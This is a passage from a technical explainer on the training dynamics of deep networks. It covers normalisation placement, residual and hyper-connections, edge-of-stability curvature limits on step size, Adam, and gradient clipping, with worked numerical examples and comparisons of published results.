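- The ReLU's output has an average square of 0.5 and a mean of about 0.40, so its variance is only 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34.
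- With a weight variance of 1/n, the units of the next layer have this same variance across the mini-batch. Normalising them divides the squared gradient by 0.34.
- Together, the two steps multiply the squared gradient by 0.5/0.34 ≈ 1.47.

The explosion comes from subtracting the mean. If batch normalisation only divided by the root-mean-square, without subtracting the mean, the factor would be 0.5/0.5 = 1. Layer normalisation also subtracts a mean, but takes it over the components of one hidden state. In a wide layer with random weights centred on zero, that mean is close to zero, so the factor is about 1.

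A factor of 1.21 per layer enlarges the gradient norm about 14,000-fold over 50 layers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train at any batch size, and the limit was almost the same with the RMSProp optimiser and on CIFAR-10. Networks with 10 to 50 layers did train, even though their gradients exploded at the start, because the first update made the gradients similar in size across layers. The early layers have the largest gradients, so their weights grow the most, and larger weights before a normalisation layer lead to smaller gradients in later steps. In deeper networks, the first update left the early layers with weights so large and gradients so small that they hardly changed afterwards. A developer who logged gradients only from the second step on would diagnose vanishing gradients in these networks, although exploding gradients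 caused the failure.

### Why the 34-layer plain network did worse

The best-known evidence for skip connections comes from the team that proposed the 2/n initialisation rule. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain and residual networks on ImageNet, all with batch normalisation and the 2/n rule. The skip connections added no weights, so each pair of networks differed only in the additions. The table gives the share of validation images that each network misclassified.

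| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The skip connections made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers, though the residual network learned faster. At 34 layers they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points.

The 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, so overfitting cannot explain its result. A lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because a 34-layer network would have the same training error if 18 of its layers matched the smaller network and the rest passed their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find that solution or anything as good. Such a solution is easy to find in a residual network, because a block passes its input on unchanged when its weights are zero.

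Kaiming He and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why deeper plain networks, which have no skip connections, had higher training error. Batch normalisation kept the forward signal from dying out, and they checked that the backpropagated gradients had "healthy norms". They suspected that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but training for three times as long did not remove the problem.

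Yang and colleagues' rate implies that a plain 34-layer network should start training with gradients several hundred times larger in the first layer than in the last. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' report of healthy gradients, but the two results are compatible if He and colleagues measured their gradients after the first update. The rate is also for fully connected networks, while He and colleagues used convolutional ones.

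The contrast was larger on CIFAR-10, where a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60% and the best of five residual networks of the same depth reached 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the higher test error to overfitting, since the network was very large for such a small dataset.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network trained only with a step size one tenth of that used for the others, and all the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so the smaller step size may explain part of the gap.

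### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an explanation they call the shattered gradients problem. They argued that in a deep plain ReLU network, the gradients for different inputs become unrelated to each other, even if each has a normal length.

The correlation between two inputs' gradients is defined over random draws of the weights. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as would happen if a separate coin toss decided each unit's state for each input. With the 2/n rule, the average squared gradient is multiplied by 2 × ½ = 1 at each layer. The average product of the two inputs' gradients is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½, because only units that are active for both inputs contribute to it. After L layers, the correlation is therefore 1/2ᴸ.

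The assumption of a quarter holds on average when the network uses batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, more and more units in the deeper layers are active for all inputs or for none. Batch normalisation makes more of the ReLUs useful, but in a plain network it also shatters the gradients.

A skip connection adds 1 to both factors, which become 2 and 3/2, so the correlation still falls exponentially but more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ. Batch normalisation inside the blocks slows the fall much more. The variance of the hidden state grows with every addition, and the normalisation in later blocks divides by it, so each successive block changes the gradient less. If each block's output is multiplied by a constant c before the addition, the correlation falls only as about 1/(c√L). For a residual network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with c = 1 and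 0.7 with c = 0.1.

Shattering matters because each update uses the average gradient over a mini-batch. If 256 gradients of equal length are unrelated, their average is about a sixteenth as long, and it points in a direction that helps few other examples. This reduction is too small to look like a vanishing gradient, so gradient norms could appear normal while training made little progress. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the first-layer gradients of 256 CIFAR-10 images. In both plain and residual networks with two layers, some groups of images had similar gradients. At 50 layers, such groups remained only in the residual network.

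"The Shattered Gradients Problem" tests whether shattering causes deep plain networks to train poorly by building plain networks that start out without it. Each unit produces two outputs, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and the next layer's initial weights for the second output are the negatives of those for the first. The two parts add up to a linear function of h, so the network starts out linear and has the same Jacobian for every input. With this initialisation, plain networks with up to 198 layers performed about as well as residual networks on CIFAR-10. The same architecture with ordinary initial weights got steadily worse with depth.

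This result does not isolate the effect of shattering, because the new initialisation also used orthogonal weight matrices. In a linear network, such matrices give dynamical isometry, which Pennington and colleagues had linked to fast learning. The formula also does not explain why the plain 18-layer network did as well as the residual one on ImageNet, since 1/2ᴸ is already about four millionths at 18 layers. Similar images probably share more active units than the formula assumes, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, which their analysis does not cover. Shattering is a plausible part of the explanation for the 34-layer result, but nobody has shown that it is the full explanation.

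### Normalising after or before each block

A transformer layer contains two blocks, an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the sum after each block, a design called post-norm:

xₗ = Norm(xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)).

Most later language models use pre-norm, which normalises only the input of the block:

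xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁)),

with one more normalisation before the output layer.

In post-norm, the direct path passes through every normalisation layer. At initialisation, a normalised hidden state has a squared length of about d, and a feed-forward block adds about d/2, so the normalisation that follows multiplies the gradient by about √(1/1.5) ≈ 0.82. After 12 such blocks, the direct path carries only about 9% of the gradient, and the rest must come through the blocks. In pre-norm, the direct path runs from the final normalisation to the first layer without passing through any other normalisation layer.

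Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, calculated and measured gradient sizes at initialisation. In post-norm models, the gradient norm of the last feed-forward weights was about 1.6 at every depth from 6 to 14 layers, and gradients shrank toward the input. In pre-norm models, gradients were nearly equal in all layers. They were smaller in deeper models because the final normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the hidden state, which grows with every residual addition.

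They then trained German-to-English translation models with and without warm-up, which gradually raises the step size from near zero over the first few thousand updates. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With Adam, the post-norm model scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. When warm-up was shortened from 4,000 updates to 500, the post-norm model scored 31.16 at one maximum step size and 2.77 at twice that size. The pre-norm model reached about 34 without warm-up, and needed nine passes through the data to match the post-norm model's result after 15.

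The experiments leave little doubt that the position of the normalisation matters, but the reason is less certain. Xiong and colleagues blame large gradients near the output, which make large early updates destructive. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) shows that gradients vanish in the post-norm decoder (the half that writes the translation) but not in the encoder (the half that reads the source text). *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a competing explanation, in which post-norm models depend more heavily on their blocks, so a small change in the weights shifts the output further. The optimiser also matters, since Xiong and colleagues found that RAdam, a variant of Adam, could train the post-norm model without warm-up.

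### The curse of depth

The drawback of pre-norm is that nothing rescales the running sum of the blocks' outputs, known as the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation of how the stream grows. If each of L blocks adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, and the stream's length is about √L. The next block must produce an output of similar length to change the stream substantially. After 64 blocks, an output of length 1 is only an eighth as long as the stream. In trained models, later blocks partly compensate by producing larger outputs, which makes the stream grow even faster.

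The backward pass has the same problem. The normalisation at the start of block l divides by the size of the stream, so Jₗ shrinks as the stream grows and I + Jₗ approaches I. Gradients neither vanish nor explode, but the late blocks contribute little. Sun and colleagues named this the curse of depth in 2025.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm language models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The variance in the last layer rose with depth, and the layers of deeper models were less useful and more redundant. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because many similar layers average out each other's errors. If so, redundant layers still help, but much less than they would if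 each built on the results of the previous one.

Sun and colleagues proposed multiplying the output of the layer normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, adopts this scaling to give deeper layers a proportional effect. At initialisation, however, the scaling reduces the relative effect of deep layers. If the output of each block is proportional to its input, and the stream starts with length 1, block 64 adds a vector an eighth as long as the stream under ordinary pre-norm. With the scaling, the stream grows more slowly, but the block's output shrinks by more, so the ratio falls to about a twentieth. Any benefit for late layers must therefore arise during training, by preventing the stream from growing much faster than √L.

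In follow-up measurements, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the scaling brought no discernible improvement in how much models used their late layers, and that it moved computation toward earlier layers. Models that began with few layers and gained more during training used their depth more on nearly every test.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, with a separate search for the best step size for each design and depth:

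- Post-norm diverged from 192 layers on.
- Pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512.
- Pre-norm with the 1/√l scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.
- DeepNet, a post-norm variant that gives the skip path extra weight, improved at every depth.

The paper promotes its own design, which had the lowest loss throughout, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The poor result for the 1/√l scaling still agrees with the earlier finding. Most safety classifiers and reward models are built on a pre-norm backbone with far fewer layers, where the likely problem is wasted computation rather than failed training.

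### Normalising in more places

Another repair normalises each block's output as well as its input:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Norm(Fₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁))).

The learned gain of the second normalisation then sets how much the block adds to the stream, whatever the size of the block's weights. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large language model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, uses this design, known as sandwich norm, because fluctuating output sizes can make pre-norm training unstable. It also starts the second gain at a smaller value in deeper networks, so that the many additions do not enlarge the stream too quickly. Sandwich norm does not remove the limit on depth, since in *LayerRoPE*'s comparison normalising before and after each block also stopped helping beyond 96 layers.

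Query-key normalisation addresses saturation of the softmax function in the attention block. For each token, attention computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of other tokens. The score for each pair is the dot product of query and key divided by √k, where k is the number of components in each vector. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores grow with them, until one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The softmax is then saturated, and almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys. With two tokens, the slope of the softmax is 0.10 at a score difference of 2 and 0.000006 at a difference of 12.

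Query-key normalisation applies RMS normalisation to every query and key before the dot product. With gains of 1, each vector has length √k, so no score can exceed √k in size (11.3 for k = 128). This stops scores from growing simply because the weights do, but two scores can still differ by enough to saturate the softmax, and learned gains can raise the limit. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on which Qwen3Guard is based, use query-key normalisation.

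### Several residual streams

The newest designs change the skip connection. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with n parallel streams, typically four. One set of learned coefficients combines the streams into the block's input, a second distributes the block's output among them, and an n × n matrix H mixes the streams. The direct path is then the product of the mixing matrices instead of the identity, so it can shrink or grow exponentially with depth, like the product of Jacobians in a plain network.

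Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured this in a 27-billion-parameter language model at DeepSeek. They tracked the largest row sum of the product of the mixing matrices (ignoring signs), which limits how much the product can amplify the forward signal, and the largest column sum, which does the same for the gradient. Both are 1 for an identity path, but the gain peaked at about 3,000. A product of 60 matrices reaches that value if each amplifies by only 14%. The loss surged at around step 12,000, when the gradient norm was also unstable. Removing the mixing would restore the identity, but in their tests the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

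Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. As *cmHC* (2026) explains, the largest singular value of such a matrix is at most 1, so it cannot amplify a signal. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this bound holds at any depth. To make H doubly stochastic, Xie and colleagues make all its entries positive with the exponential function, then alternately divide each row and each column by its sum. With four streams, the method adds 6.7% to training time. DeepSeek has since adopted it in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

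*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of these divisions does not make the matrix exactly doubly stochastic. Small errors are tolerable, since an excess of 0.1% per matrix adds up to only 6% over 60 matrices. More importantly, the constraint prevents amplification but not shrinkage. Suppose each mixing step keeps 90% of each of two streams and takes 10% from the other. Their average stays the same, but their difference shrinks by a fifth at every step, leaving about a millionth of it after 60 steps. The same happens to the gradient in the backward pass. The direct path therefore preserves the streams' average, but differences between them fade unless later blocks renew them.

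## How the curvature of the loss limits the step size

Training can diverge even when skip connections and normalisation keep the gradient at a reasonable size in every layer. The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. If the slope changes a lot over the length of an update, the update overshoots. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, so it limits the step size.

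### Large gradients and long steps

Take a single weight w with the loss ½λw². The minimum is at w = 0, so w is also the error. The slope is λw, and the curvature (the second derivative) is λ everywhere. Gradient descent replaces w with

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. If η is above 2/λ, each step lands farther away than the last.

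For λ = 100, the step size limit is 0.02. At η = 0.019, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, and 50 steps reduce it to 0.5% of its initial size. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, so in 50 steps the error grows 117-fold and the loss almost 14,000-fold. The run diverges at this step size even if it starts close to the minimum, with an initial error of 0.001 and a first gradient of only 0.1. With λ = 1 and w = 1,000, the first gradient is 1,000, but the same step size reduces the error by 2.1% at every step.

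On a quadratic, then, the size of the gradient doesn't affect whether training diverges, but it does on a loss with a cliff. Suppose the slope is 1,000 on a wall that is 0.01 wide, and the loss is nearly flat on both sides. With η = 0.021, one update from the wall moves the weight by 21, or 2,100 times the width of the wall. In a log, a cliff appears as one huge gradient followed by a jump, which gradient clipping can prevent. Overshooting can begin with an ordinary gradient norm, which then grows by a steady factor while the gradient reverses direction at every step.

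On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with the eigenvalue in place of λ. Every direction uses the same step size, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, sets the limit for the whole network. With η = 0.019, the error in a direction with curvature 100 falls to 1% of its initial value in 44 steps, while the same reduction in a direction with curvature 0.01 takes about 24,000 steps. A run that is slow for this reason can look stalled, although its gradient still gives a correct descent direction.

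### The descent lemma

The descent lemma extends the limit to losses that are not quadratic. Let f be the loss, g its gradient, and L the smoothness constant, which here means that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds L at any weights. Then

f(after the step) ≤ f(before the step) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖g‖².

To first order, the step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². Curvature can cancel at most ½Lη²‖g‖² of this, so the loss is certain to fall at every step if η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/L.

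A step size below 2/L is sufficient to lower the loss, but not necessary. A larger step can still lower it if the gradient lies mostly in flat directions, or if the sharpness, which describes the curvature at the current weights, is well below L. This second case is possible because L is a bound for all weights.

### A head on frozen features

L can be calculated for a linear head on a frozen backbone, but not for most networks. For a reward model, let u be the difference between the final hidden states of the preferred and the rejected response, so that the reward difference d is the dot product of u with the head's weights. The second derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to d is p(1 − p), where p = σ(d), which is at most ¼. The curvature for one pair is therefore at most a quarter of the squared length of u, and the average over many pairs cannot exceed the largest value for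 any single pair. If the longest u has length 100, then L = 2,500 and the step size must stay below 0.0008.

The same bound applies to a classifier with one logit, with the hidden state in place of u. HaloGuard's hidden states have 1,024 components with a root-mean-square of 4.2, so their length is about 134. For a one-logit head on these states, L is about 4,500 and the step-size limit is about 0.0004. HaloGuard has two logits, which doubles L and halves the limit. Preference pairs often allow a larger step because whatever the two hidden states share cancels in u. If two states of length 134 differ by a vector of length 20, L is 100 and the limit is 0.02.

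The loss can stay finite even when the step size exceeds the limit. Suppose every pair has the same u, of length 100, and the annotators chose the first response in 60% of cases. The best possible head has σ(d) = 0.6 and a loss of 0.673. With η = 0.01, more than ten times the limit, d moves from 0 to 10, then to −30, 30, −10, 50 and back to 10, and the cycle repeats. During the cycle, the loss ranges from 4 to 20 and the accuracy switches between 60% and 40%. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss never exceeds 1, so the loss stays finite and the run would finish without a numerical error.

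### Testing the classical argument

The classical advice on choosing a step size for a whole network rests on three premises:

1. Near the current weights, a quadratic with the same slope and curvature is a good model of the loss.
2. On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.
3. The sharpness stays roughly where it was when the developer chose η.

If all three hold, the loss falls at every step when the step size is below 2/sharpness, and training diverges when it is larger. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by measuring the sharpness throughout training. They used the whole training set for every update, which removes the noise of mini-batches.

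The third premise failed first. In a small tanh network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. Just past the threshold, as the second premise predicts, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, farther each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

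The run then recovered. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over long stretches. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues also tested the first premise by switching mid-run from the real loss to its quadratic approximation. Before the sharpness reached the threshold, the two gave nearly the same loss curve. At the edge of stability, the quadratic version soon diverged, while training on the real loss continued to make progress.

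The step size appears to limit how high the sharpness rises. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new threshold. A developer who lowers the step size to gain a safety margin may therefore lose that margin as training continues.

Staying below the threshold throughout training can also be very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with batch normalisation along the path that infinitely small steps would take, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To be stable for the whole run, a step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

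These results held for many activation functions, for convolutional networks and for a small transformer. Wide or shallow networks and networks trained on small or easy datasets sharpened less, so a classically safe step size may be practical for them. The classical argument is still sound for a head on frozen features, because the bound on L holds for every value of the head's weights.

### How overshooting lowers the sharpness

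Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings do not grow forever. A valley in two weights, w and s, shows the mechanism. Let the loss be ½sw² − αs, so that s is the curvature across the valley and the second term makes gradient descent raise s at a steady rate. The updates are

w ← (1 − ηs)w and s ← s + η(α − w²/2).

Four stages follow:

- While w is small, s rises by about ηα per step. This is progressive sharpening.
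- Once s passes 2/η, w changes sign at every step and grows.
- When w² exceeds 2α, s begins to fall. The term w²/2 has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so the swings push s down even though w itself averages out.
- When s drops below 2/η, w shrinks again and the cycle restarts.

The quadratic approximation doesn't capture this effect because it holds s fixed. The effect comes from the third derivative of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes. Damian and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, gradient descent at the edge stays close to the path of a procedure that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their predictions matched the loss and sharpness in their own versions of Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

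The explanation has two gaps. Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening rather than derive it, and they assume that only one direction is unstable at a time, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise to near 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. In other well-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often much farther below this threshold.

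### Why training reaches the threshold

Self-stabilisation explains what happens near 2/η, but not why training gets there in the first place. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an answer based on adding up the loss changes of a whole run. If a step has length a, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

−(a²/2)(2/η − r).

The loss falls on a step if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. The total change over the run is limited because the loss cannot fall below zero, so if the run keeps taking long steps, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, must be close to 2/η. For example, if η = 0.02, the loss falls from 2.3 to almost zero, and the squared step lengths add up to 10, this average is 100 − 2 × 2.3/10 = 99.54.

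Litman's guarantee that r approaches 2/η holds only if the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit. On a quadratic with λ = 50 and η = 0.02, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, and the curvature stays at half the threshold. Because the proof uses no special property of neural networks, it does not explain why they keep taking long steps, and progressive sharpening still needs its own explanation.

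Sharpness can also settle far from 2/η. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimisers, using the whole training set for each update. They then divided the measured sharpness by each optimiser's theoretical threshold. For plain gradient descent, the median ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest step size to 1.62 at the largest. AdaGrad, which scales each weight's step by its accumulated past gradients, reached a ratio of 21.

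Lee and Lee's proposed explanation is that the sharpness describes the steepest direction, while the optimiser may be moving in another. They replace it with a ratio based on the curvature along the actual update, and the median of this ratio stayed at or below about 1 for every optimiser. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because the ratio is defined so that, when the update points downhill, it is below 1 exactly when the step lowers the loss. A median near or below 1 is therefore expected in any run whose loss falls more often than it rises. The result does show that a sharpness above the threshold is not enough to conclude that a run is unstable.

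*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies training before it reaches the edge of stability. It compares ten optimisers on CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 4,096 and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1. Once corrected for how much each optimiser amplifies a steady gradient, the curves of loss and sharpness almost coincided until each optimiser reached its own threshold. This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network and the data, and that the optimiser determines only where it stops. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness fell and did not recover within the 200,000 steps that every run lasted. Those runs covered only the start of the path that runs with larger steps followed, so they might have sharpened later.

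### Adam and mini-batches

Because Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, the curvature that matters is the sharpness after the same rescaling. Its threshold is

2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)),

where β₁ controls how slowly the running average of the gradient forgets. At the usual β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η. A 2022 study by Cohen and others found that the rescaled sharpness rises to this threshold and stays near it.

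Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, explain why Adam stays near the edge of stability. When Adam overshoots, the gradients grow, so it divides by a larger number and its effective steps shrink. When training is stable, the gradients shrink, so Adam divides by a smaller number and its effective steps grow until it overshoots again. This feedback occurs even on a quadratic, where the curvature never changes and plain gradient descent has no edge of stability.

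With η = 0.001, the threshold is 38,000. For a single weight with a curvature of 100, Adam exceeds this threshold whenever the root of the averaged squared gradient is below 100/38,000 ≈ 0.0026. Very small gradients therefore make Adam unstable here, and the weight can oscillate permanently with gradients of about that size. A gradient norm that levels off at a small positive value does not necessarily mean that the model has more to learn.

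Fong and Yang also found that the rescaled sharpness can stay well above the threshold, especially with β₁ = 0, while the curvature along the rescaled gradient stays close to the threshold. When that curvature is at the threshold, successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. They observed such reversals in image classifiers, recurrent networks and the language model GPT-2 medium. Their proofs cover Adam with momentum on quadratic losses, but on general losses they cover only Adam without momentum.

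Mini-batches lower the sharpness at which training settles. Cohen and colleagues found that large batches gave nearly the same 2/η plateau as the whole dataset, and that smaller batches gave lower values. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, trace this to self-stabilisation. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction, α the rate of progressive sharpening and β the strength of the push toward flatter regions. The sharpness holds still when the average of x² is 2α/β. Gradient noise with variance σ² along that direction adds η²σ² to x² at every step, so the remaining dynamics must shrink x to keep the balance. This requires a sharpness below 2/η, by

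ηβσ²/(4α).

If α and β stay the same, halving the batch size roughly doubles σ² and therefore the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on several CIFAR-10 networks. Their proof requires the noise to be limited, so it is least reliable for the smallest batches.

With mini-batches, a different quantity, which Andreyev and Beneventano named batch sharpness, does reach 2/η. It is the curvature of a mini-batch's own loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. The table gives the thresholds for a step size of 0.01, with momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to the current one, and Adam's β₁ both set to 0.9.

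| Training method | Curvature that matters | Threshold | Value at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| With standard (Polyak) momentum | sharpness | 3.8/η | 380 |
| With Nesterov momentum | sharpness | 1.36/η | 136 |
| Adam | sharpness after rescaling | 38/η | 3,800 |
| Mini-batch gradient descent | batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 |

Cohen and colleagues also ran a simpler test that needs no eigenvalues. They trained the small tanh network with η = 0.01 and mini-batches of 32, and estimated how much the next update would change the full training loss on average. The average change was sometimes a decrease and sometimes an increase. For an update with half the step size or twice the batch size, it would consistently have been a decrease.

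### Does batch normalisation smooth the loss?

If curvature limits the step size, a layer that reduces curvature should allow larger steps. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argue that this is the main benefit of batch normalisation. The usual explanation at the time was that batch normalisation helps by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers change.

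Santurkar and colleagues tested the older explanation by training a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with random noise added after each batch normalisation layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, so the inputs to the next layer were less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without. This is strong evidence against the older explanation, at least for this network.

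Santurkar and colleagues found evidence of smoothing by moving along the gradient at various points in training and measuring how much the loss and the gradient changed. With batch normalisation, the gradient changed far less, by close to two orders of magnitude early in training. Other normalisation schemes that did not stabilise the input distributions gave similar smoothing and gains in speed. Santurkar and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalisation improves bounds on the gradient and on how fast it changes.

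There are several reasons not to treat this smoothness as a fixed property of the network:

- The VGG whose sharpness rose about 350-fold in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had batch normalisation. They confirmed that such networks also reach the edge of stability, where the step size largely determines the sharpness.
- Pointwise measurements can mislead. With very small steps, Cohen and colleagues sometimes found a sharpness below 2/η at the weights that training visited, but just above 2/η in between.
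- In deep networks without skip connections, batch normalisation makes gradients explode at the start of training, as Yang and colleagues showed. Smoothing in a VGG does not imply smoothing at every depth.

The scale of the weights helps explain why batch normalisation tolerates large steps. Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer halves their gradient and divides the curvature by four. Changing the length of these weights does not affect the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to them and every plain gradient step makes them longer. For weights of length 1, a gradient of length 10 and η = 0.16, the new length is √(1 + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9, and this growth alone divides the curvature by about 3.6. An oversized step therefore makes the next step less likely to overshoot. Weight decay counteracts this effect by shrinking the weights.

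### Cross-entropy and fine-tuned language models

With cross-entropy, the sharpness often falls near the end of training. The loss contributes the factor p(1 − p) to the curvature, which is 0.25 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50% and 0.0099 when it gives it 99%. This factor shrinks as the predictions become confident, which lowers the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues checked this on a classifier that separates photographs of aeroplanes and cars. When they left the factor out of the calculation, the curvature kept rising until the end of training.

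A late fall in sharpness therefore does not show that the network has reached a region that will stay flat. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same factor. At d = 5 its curvature is about a 38th of its value at d = 0, but a new set of pairs that the model cannot rank would restore the full curvature. A step size that was safe at the end of one dataset may then be too large at the start of the next. Because reward models usually see each pair only once and annotators often disagree, many predictions may never become confident enough for sharpness to fall in this way.

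Most of the evidence for the edge of stability comes from small image classifiers trained from scratch, often with the whole dataset in every update. The language models in these experiments are a two-layer transformer and GPT-2 medium. A safety classifier or reward model may behave differently because it starts from pretrained weights, trains briefly on mini-batches, and usually has a wide backbone. Sharpness rises less in wide networks, and a short run may end before it reaches the threshold.

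The sharpness of a pretrained backbone on the new task may already exceed the threshold when fine-tuning begins. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that networks in this position sometimes jump to a flatter region and then train normally. Such a jump does little harm to a randomly initialised network, but in a pretrained one it could destroy features that the classifier needs, which is one reason to begin with small steps.

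Developers can check whether a step is too long for the local curvature without computing a Hessian. They can save the weights and the optimiser's state, apply the next update from that point once at full size and once at half size, and compare the loss on a fixed set of examples. If the full update often raises the loss and the half-sized one lowers it, the step is too long. This is normal at the edge of stability, and the step needs to be smaller only if the loss has also stopped falling over longer stretches. If neither update changes the loss much, curvature is probably not what is slowing training.

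## Clipping, warm-up, adaptive optimisers and loss spikes

A step size that suits most of a run can be too large for an unusually steep mini-batch or for the first few hundred updates, and too small for layers with tiny gradients. Gradient clipping shrinks extreme updates, warm-up keeps the first updates small, and Adam rescales the update of each weight. Developers of large language models use all three, yet their runs still have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

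### Gradient clipping

Clipping replaces the gradient g with

g · min(1, c/‖g‖),

where c is a threshold. If the gradient norm is 50 and c = 1, clipping multiplies every component by 0.02. The direction stays the same, and with η = 0.1 plain gradient descent moves the weights by 0.1 instead of 5. A gradient with a norm of 0.001 passes through unchanged, so clipping does nothing for vanishing gradients. Most developers clip the gradient of the whole network at once, so an explosion in one layer shrinks the updates of all the others by the same factor.

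Clipping limits overshooting but does not stop it. With a curvature of 100 and a learning rate of η = 0.021, unclipped gradient descent diverges. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, the weight jumps back and forth indefinitely between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, each about 0.01 away from it.

The descent lemma cannot explain why clipping speeds up training, because it assumes one limit L on the curvature everywhere. In *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019), Zhang and colleagues found that the curvature varies a great deal during training and tends to be high where the gradient is large. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, relaxed smoothness:

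curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁‖g‖.

The loss cosh(w) = (eʷ + e⁻ʷ)/2 satisfies this condition with L₀ = L₁ = 1. At w = 10, its slope and curvature are both about 11,000. A fixed step size of 1/11,000 is safe there, but gradient descent then takes about 33,000 steps to bring w down to 0.1, because that step size is far too small near the minimum. For clipping, *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) gives a step size of 1/L₀ and a threshold of L₀/L₁. Both are 1 here, so every step has length 1 and w reaches the minimum in ten steps.

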